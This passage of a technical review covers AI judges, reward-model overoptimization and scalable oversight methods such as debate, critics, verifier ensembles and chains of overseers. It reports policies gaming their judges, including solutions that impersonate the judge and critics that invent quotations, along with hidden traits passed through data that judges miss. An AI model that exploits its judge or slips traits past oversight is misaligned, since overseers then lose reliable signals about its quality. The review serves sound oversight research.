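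The size effect isn't consistent, since the best source in the table is also one of the largest. GPT-4's last place is probably due more to the test than to the quality of its answers. Its answers were shorter, and the researchers suspect that the GPT model used for the comparison preferred longer ones.

Which answers were selected mattered less than which model wrote them. The same learner scored 13.9 when it trained on the answer a reward model rated best of five from Gemma-2 9B for each request, and 12.0 when it trained on the worst of the five.

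These results fit the finding about mistakes if the learner benefits from a source whose style it can easily follow and whose errors differ from its own. The two studies also tested opposite situations, since most of the models writing answers here were stronger than the learners.

A close match between models carries a risk that anyone judging the text is unlikely to notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Model judges that looked for the trait in the data couldn't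 reliably find it.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If two models start from the same parameters, training one a small step towards the other's outputs, on any data, also moves its parameters towards the other's. The numbers carry traces of the parameters that produced them, even though they mean nothing to an outside reader.

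The learners in these experiments imitated text that another model had written. A yes-or-no label contains much less information than a list of numbers, so a judge that supplies only labels would probably need many more examples to pass on a trait. A developer worried about this can take the labels or answers from a model with a different base model, but may then lose the advantage that learners seem to get from training on the output of their own model family.

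## Training a model to score well with its judge

A judge that filters data can only select from existing examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) keeps generating new ones, and each round of training makes it produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a flattering phrase that always puts it in the judge's top tenth. A filter that keeps the top tenth raises the phrase's share to one in 1,000, which will hardly affect a learner. But if the policy learns to reproduce the kept responses and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches 1% after the second round, 10% after the third and 100% after the fourth. Real training would not follow these figures exactly. A test of the judge on 1,000 responses from before training would probably not include the phrase even once.

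Quality under the true standard often rises at first and then falls, while the judge's scores keep rising. Training past the peak in true quality is called overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Choosing the best of n responses

Overoptimization can happen without training. A developer can have a fixed model write $n$ responses to a request and keep the one the judge scores highest, a method known as best-of-n. Raising $n$ optimizes the judge's score more strongly.

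Suppose the true quality of ordinary responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge scores them perfectly. One response in 1,000 is defective, with a true quality of −3, but the judge scores it above every ordinary response.

| n | Chance of picking a defective response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
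| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −3.0 |

The judge judges 99.9% of responses correctly. It is very useful for picking the best of 100 responses, but using it to pick the best of 1,000 gives a worse result than using no judge.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken far too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. Because they treated the gold model's scores as true quality, they could see exactly when optimising against a smaller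 model began to make the responses worse. The models are very old now, but later work still uses this design.

In one example, a 12-million-parameter judge scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response it scored highest out of 10 was the right answer, a sponge. The highest out of 100 was about a tornado, which the judge scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model wasn't a perfect standard either.

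**Distance from the starting policy.** Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the current policy gives response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy gave it. If the policy's typical responses are now 100 times more likely than they were, the divergence is about $\log 100$, or 4.6. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

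With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold model's average score, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods, but in both $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

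**Where the curves peak.** The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. The divergence there is $d^2 = 6.25$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. By $d = 5$, the gain has fallen back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak score from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the judge lets the policy train much further before its quality declines.

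$\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size. A larger judge therefore helped mainly by delaying the decline and making it less steep. A developer who compared judges only early in training might see little difference between them.

Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain why quality falls. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0, and the noise has half the variance of the true quality. A response that scores 3 then has an expected true quality of 2. The score overstates the quality of that response, but a higher score still means better quality on average.

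Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from responses unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than anyone wants. On this account, the larger judges have a smaller $\beta$ because they generalise better to unfamiliar responses.

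Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Retraining the judge on the policy's newer responses should help more. If the developer does this in $k$ equal stages, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the example with $\beta = 0.4$, four stages would add 2.5 to a peak of 1.8, which seems unrealistically large. The prediction assumes that every new judge is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

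### Training on preferences without a separate judge

Developers can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy then acts as its own judge, because the change in a response's probability serves as that response's score.

The rise and fall still occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. When the limits on distance were loose, the models often performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally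 well.

The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, and the largest declined least. The smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. Larger policies had larger judges here, which may have offset any tendency of larger policies to exploit a judge sooner.

### How much preference data the judge needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how the benefit of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward satisfies

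$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given request. If $K$ is the smaller term, the policy could usefully move further. If the other term is smaller, moving further can't raise the limit, and the policy risks overoptimization. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

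Returns to data diminish very quickly under this formula. With $p = 0.5$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to judge responses from those labels. They measured the highest gold score each judge could reach by picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. This highest score grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$ for all three sizes. For the smallest judge, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The trend persisted even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

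The upper limit holds for any judge in the mathematical model, but only because the model assumes that a judge has no information about responses missing from its comparisons. A pretrained judge already has a lot of this information, so the formula doesn't show that a developer with little preference data gains nothing from a more capable judge. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model. They didn't train a policy, which could have moved towards kinds of response that the fixed model almost never writes.

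### Varying the judge and the policy separately

Raychev and colleagues did train policies. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted for. They used it to label pairs of human-written stories, then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy repeatedly wrote two new stories for the same prompt and trained with DPO on the judge's choice.

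Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. With a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and a 4B policy's near step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460.

In a separate comparison involving a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The judge's and gold model's scales have different zero points, so only the changes are comparable.

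The earlier peaks suggest that larger policies exploit a judge faster. But in 2022, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results could be right if the larger Qwen3 policies moved further with each step, but the surviving distance records from those runs aren't good enough to check this. The 2022 comparison had only two policy sizes, and the larger policy moved less per step.

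Peaking early didn't make the 8B policy worse overall. The table gives the average gold rating of each policy's five best checkpoints:

| Judge | Policy | With a verdict-only judge | With a reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 4B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Across all runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size was associated with gains of 176 and 119, respectively. Unlike a larger policy, a larger judge adds to the cost of training but not of running the finished model.

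The best result in the table came from a policy twice the size of its judge. With the verdict-only judge, that policy peaked at step 450, so it did not show the early decline seen with the reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused that decline.

The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Readers would presumably mind, but the gold model compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition. The gold model was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, which may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A different, larger Qwen3 model preferred the stories from the verdict-only runs in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

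### Judges from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Two other comparisons kept the policy at 7 billion parameters and varied the judge among 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. They used ordinary benchmarks, not a gold model, to measure the results.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia trained reward models from the 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 models. With the 7B judge, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With the 72B judge, answer length stayed much more stable. The policy trained with the 72B judge also scored about 3% higher on the 2025 AIME maths competition, while results on code differed by less than 1%. The training prompts contained no maths or code, so neither result measures how well the judges marked those subjects.

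This difference was hard to predict from standard accuracy tests. The 7B judge scored 92.0% on RewardBench and the 72B judge 95.2%. Small judges are weakest when the worse response has the more attractive style, as the earlier evidence on preference judges showed, and reinforcement learning produces more and more such responses.

Changes to the training method made the 7B judge more usable. The basic version, which already penalised distance from the starting policy, ran for 350 steps before it became unstable. Wang and colleagues extended training to 950 steps by limiting extreme rewards and changing how they averaged the loss over long and short responses. The policy's score on ArenaHard, a chat test, rose from 46.6 to 50.8, but its AIME25 score fell from 52.6 to 51.2. The 72B judge didn't need these changes.

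Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, trained a vision-language model to decide when to zoom in on part of an image. The judge had an easier job, which was to decide whether the model's answer meant the same as a reference answer when the wording differed. Its size still made a large difference to accuracy on three sets of questions about detailed images:

| Judge | V* | HRbench-4K | HRbench-8K |
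|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| 7B | 80.1% | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| 14B | 85.9% | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| 32B | 88.0% | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| 72B | 90.1% | 76.9% | 74.0% |

On V*, increasing the judge's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 5.8 points, and increasing it from 32 to 72 billion added 2.1. Ma and colleagues attribute the differences to noisier rewards from the smaller judges. That is surprising for such a simple task, since even GPT-4o-mini matched human verdicts on final answers almost perfectly in earlier work. The comparison doesn't include the judges' error rates, so it's hard to tell whether the 7B judge often misread answers or a few systematic mistakes caused most of the noise.

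### Does the judge have to be larger than the policy?

The evidence doesn't support a required ratio of judge size to policy size. These are some of the ratios that the experiments tested:

| Experiment | Judge | Policy | Judge size ÷ policy size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 12M | 6B | 0.002 | Quality rose, then fell |
| Raychev and colleagues, verdict-only | 4B | 8B | 0.5 | Quality rose almost to the end |
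| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning | 4B | 8B | 0.5 | Quality peaked early |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 7B | 1 | Answers grew longer |
| Ma and colleagues | 7B | 7B | 1 | Large gain, but smaller than with larger judges |
| Wang and colleagues | 72B | 7B | 10 | Stable training |

The same ratio of judge size to policy size gave good or bad results depending on how the developers had trained the judge and what it had to decide. Even a judge 500 times smaller than its policy was useful for a while. A weak judge limits how far a developer can safely train the policy, and the developer needs a more trustworthy measure, such as a small set of expert labels, to know when to stop.

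Choosing a judge larger than the policy is still reasonable if one is available, because larger judges nearly always gave better results. But that may be due to the judge's absolute ability, with the policy's size making little difference. Testing this would take a full grid of judge and policy sizes, with each combination trained long enough to find its peak. Raychev and colleagues came closest, but they varied the judge only with a 4B policy and the policy only with a 4B judge.

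These experiments also provide little evidence about policies more capable than anything that could label data for their judges. In all three gold-model studies, the gold model was at least as large as the policy, so the judges learned from labels given by a model that was probably hard for the policy to fool. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas could fail for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Such a policy could find a judge's weaknesses by reasoning rather than by chance, and quality might then fall much sooner than the curves predict.

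## Helping a weak judge with debate, critique and further judges

A developer who has no stronger model to label a judge's training data can help the judge in other ways, for example by having a second strong model look for flaws in an answer. This is part of the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The argument that a weak judge could manage it has three premises:

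1. Learners will become more capable than their judges.
2. Judging an answer can be easier than producing it.
3. Help from other models can make judging easier still.

Some models already overtake their judges during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the learner started slightly below that but soon passed it.

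There is also decent evidence that models judge better than they solve when answers are checkable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models which solved 60–74% of programming and logic problems gave the right verdict on 76–91% of proposed answers. A model that approved all of its own answers would only match its solve rate, so the difference seems to reflect real checking. (On trivia, as earlier experiments showed, models gain almost nothing from checking their own answers.)

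Most of the research concerns whether help makes judging easier, and the results are mixed.

### Debate and what the judge can't see

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other in front of a judge and rewarding the winner. If one copy claims that a 2,000-line program is correct and the other replies that it crashes on an empty list, the judge only needs to understand what the program does with an empty list. OpenAI describes the hope that debaters will narrow a dispute until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly.

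Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy to complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Real debaters aren't perfect, so the analogy is more a reason to try debate than evidence that it works.

Many early experiments hid information from the judge. In the reading-comprehension debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the judge saw only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. Debate can help such a judge just by revealing evidence, which is different from helping a judge who can see everything but can't work out the answer.

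*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) added maths, coding, logic and image tasks, and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Judges did better with debate on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. That consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time. When the consultant could choose its own side, debate had no consistent advantage, although it did help judges when the stronger model was wrong. Debate also helped less when the judge could see all the relevant information.

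### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used the fairer comparison and hid nothing from the judge. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

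| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Gain from debate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

The small changes for gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B could be chance. In those two pairs, unlike the other three, the critics were no better at spotting wrong answers than the judge alone, and the judges mostly stopped checking. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Otherwise it mostly summarised what the critic had said. These differences may explain the small changes, but Elasky and colleagues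 acknowledge that with only five pairs this is still a hypothesis.

The gain also depends on how good the judge is without help. For the first pair in the table, debate raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.833, a gain of about 14 points. A simpler prompt improved the unaided judge and reduced the gain to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with the 122B model reduced it to 3.3 points. Scores with a critic stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout.

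In all three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect adopted the stronger model's verdicts, so a developer who trusted the critic could have got about the same labels by asking it directly. A developer would keep the weak judge because the critic might not be trustworthy, but this experiment doesn't test that case, because nobody had trained the critics to win.

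Debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which in most training is more harmful than rejecting correct ones. The critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and further rounds added nothing. A second independent consultant didn't help, so the gain wasn't just due to extra computation.

In an earlier experiment by two members of the team, judges approved 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% without it. The experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The researchers blamed faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and a later review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

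### People who defer to the model

Human judges can also fail to check what a model tells them. Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

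Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Few participants could have known the answers. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both sides, a little like a one-round debate. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall.

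In the second study, 106 paid freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers online. Those who received the model's suggestions about what to check scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

These models are old, and a newer one might give better suggestions. But it would probably also make fewer obvious mistakes, and people would have more reason to trust it. The studies also provide a useful baseline. A developer should check whether an assisted judge does better than accepting everything the model writes.

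### Training on the judge's verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate as a source of rewards. The learner wrote a solution, a critic argued against it within a limit of 50 to 150 words, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the learner received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both learner and critic and learned from both roles. The team used the true answers only to measure the results.

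| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers, but it helped more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the learner's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer wouldn't need true answers to know when to stop training.

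The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The limit fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that players trained on debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), on easier maths problems, improved the learner's accuracy but produced critics that misled the judge.

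When the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, critics began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the learner reply to the critic then helped, bringing accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic. Replies made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the critics there hadn't been trained to win and so gave the other side less to correct.

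It is unclear how much it helps to train the critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) selected the best of several arguments as a stand-in for training, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. That critic learned slowly, although one trained only to classify solutions did so accurately. Being able to recognise a wrong answer is evidently not enough to persuade a weak judge.

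In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models that disagreed work together to find the source of their disagreement, instead of debating. Either model could change its answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Since one of the two original answers was correct, picking between them at random would give 50%. The method assumes that both models are honest, so it doesn't protect the judge from a deceptive one.

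### Combining weak verifiers

A developer can also combine several weak judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes Weaver, which uses 33 reward models and prompted judges with up to 72 billion parameters to pick the best of 100 answers to each question:

1. Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote for or against the answer and drops verifiers that seem uninformative.
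2. It estimates how accurate each verifier is, mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. It needs true labels for only about 1% of the questions.
3. It gives the more accurate verifiers more weight and picks the answer most likely to be right.

Agreement can reveal accuracy if the verifiers make independent mistakes. In a simplified version, each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If verifiers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ and agree on a share $c_{ij}$ of answers, then

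$$2c_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Suppose three verifiers are all better than chance, and the three pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of answers. The only accuracies that fit are 90%, 80% and 60%. Each verifier's weight is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is its accuracy, which gives 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. If the best verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, a simple majority rejects the answer but the weighted vote accepts it. If half of all answers are correct, the weighted vote has a 60% chance of being right in this case.

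These are average results on four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers:

| How to choose the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first one | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Ten top-ranked reward models, equal weights | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver also helped smaller models. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, it scored 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of its accuracy. The paper suggests using Weaver to label training data but doesn't test this.

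Shared mistakes can make these accuracy estimates badly wrong. Suppose a developer has one verifier that is right 90% of the time and two identical copies of another that is right 60% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the better verifier on 58% of answers. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for the better verifier.

Models' mistakes overlap even when the verifiers aren't exact copies, and the juries described earlier gained less than independent votes would have. Using as many as 15 verifiers instead of the best single one improved accuracy by up to 8.5 points, with each added verifier helping less. The paper attributes the shrinking gains to biases that verifiers share on hard questions.

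### Chains of overseers

If the learner is far more capable than any trusted judge, a developer could have the judge oversee a slightly stronger model, then have that model oversee a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates when this would work.

They treat oversight as a game and give each player an Elo rating for its skill at that game. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

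$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point advantage gives 91%. Each player's skill depends on its general capability $g$:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

A model with general capability below $g_1$ can't do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its skill at the task rises linearly with general capability, with slope $\alpha$. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as anyone can. The team found this pattern in a simple counting game, using Chatbot Arena ratings to represent general capability.

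In one debate experiment, models from early 2025 or before argued assigned sides of 20 questions from each of four datasets, in front of judges that couldn't see any source text. More capable models were better judges on three of the datasets, while results on the fourth changed little with capability. More capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. That is encouraging, but these debaters were only prompted, and debaters trained to win may be much more persuasive.

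A chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose both players' skill rises one point for each point of general capability. Let $\Delta$ be the capability gap between the first overseer and the final model, and let $A$ be the overseer's advantage against an equally capable opponent. With $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

With $\Delta=800$ and $A=400$, this gives:

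| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 27% |

Shorter steps are easier to oversee, but each one adds another chance to fail. If the overseer has no advantage at equal capability ($A=0$), Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best, and here it would succeed only 1% of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent, so the real success rate could be lower if one overseer misses a flaw and passes it on to the next.

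With a 400-point gap in general capability and the best number of steps, debate has an estimated success rate of 51.7%. A judge that picks a side at random would succeed in 50% of single debates. For a chain of two debates to succeed 50% of the time, each debate would have to succeed about 71% of the time.
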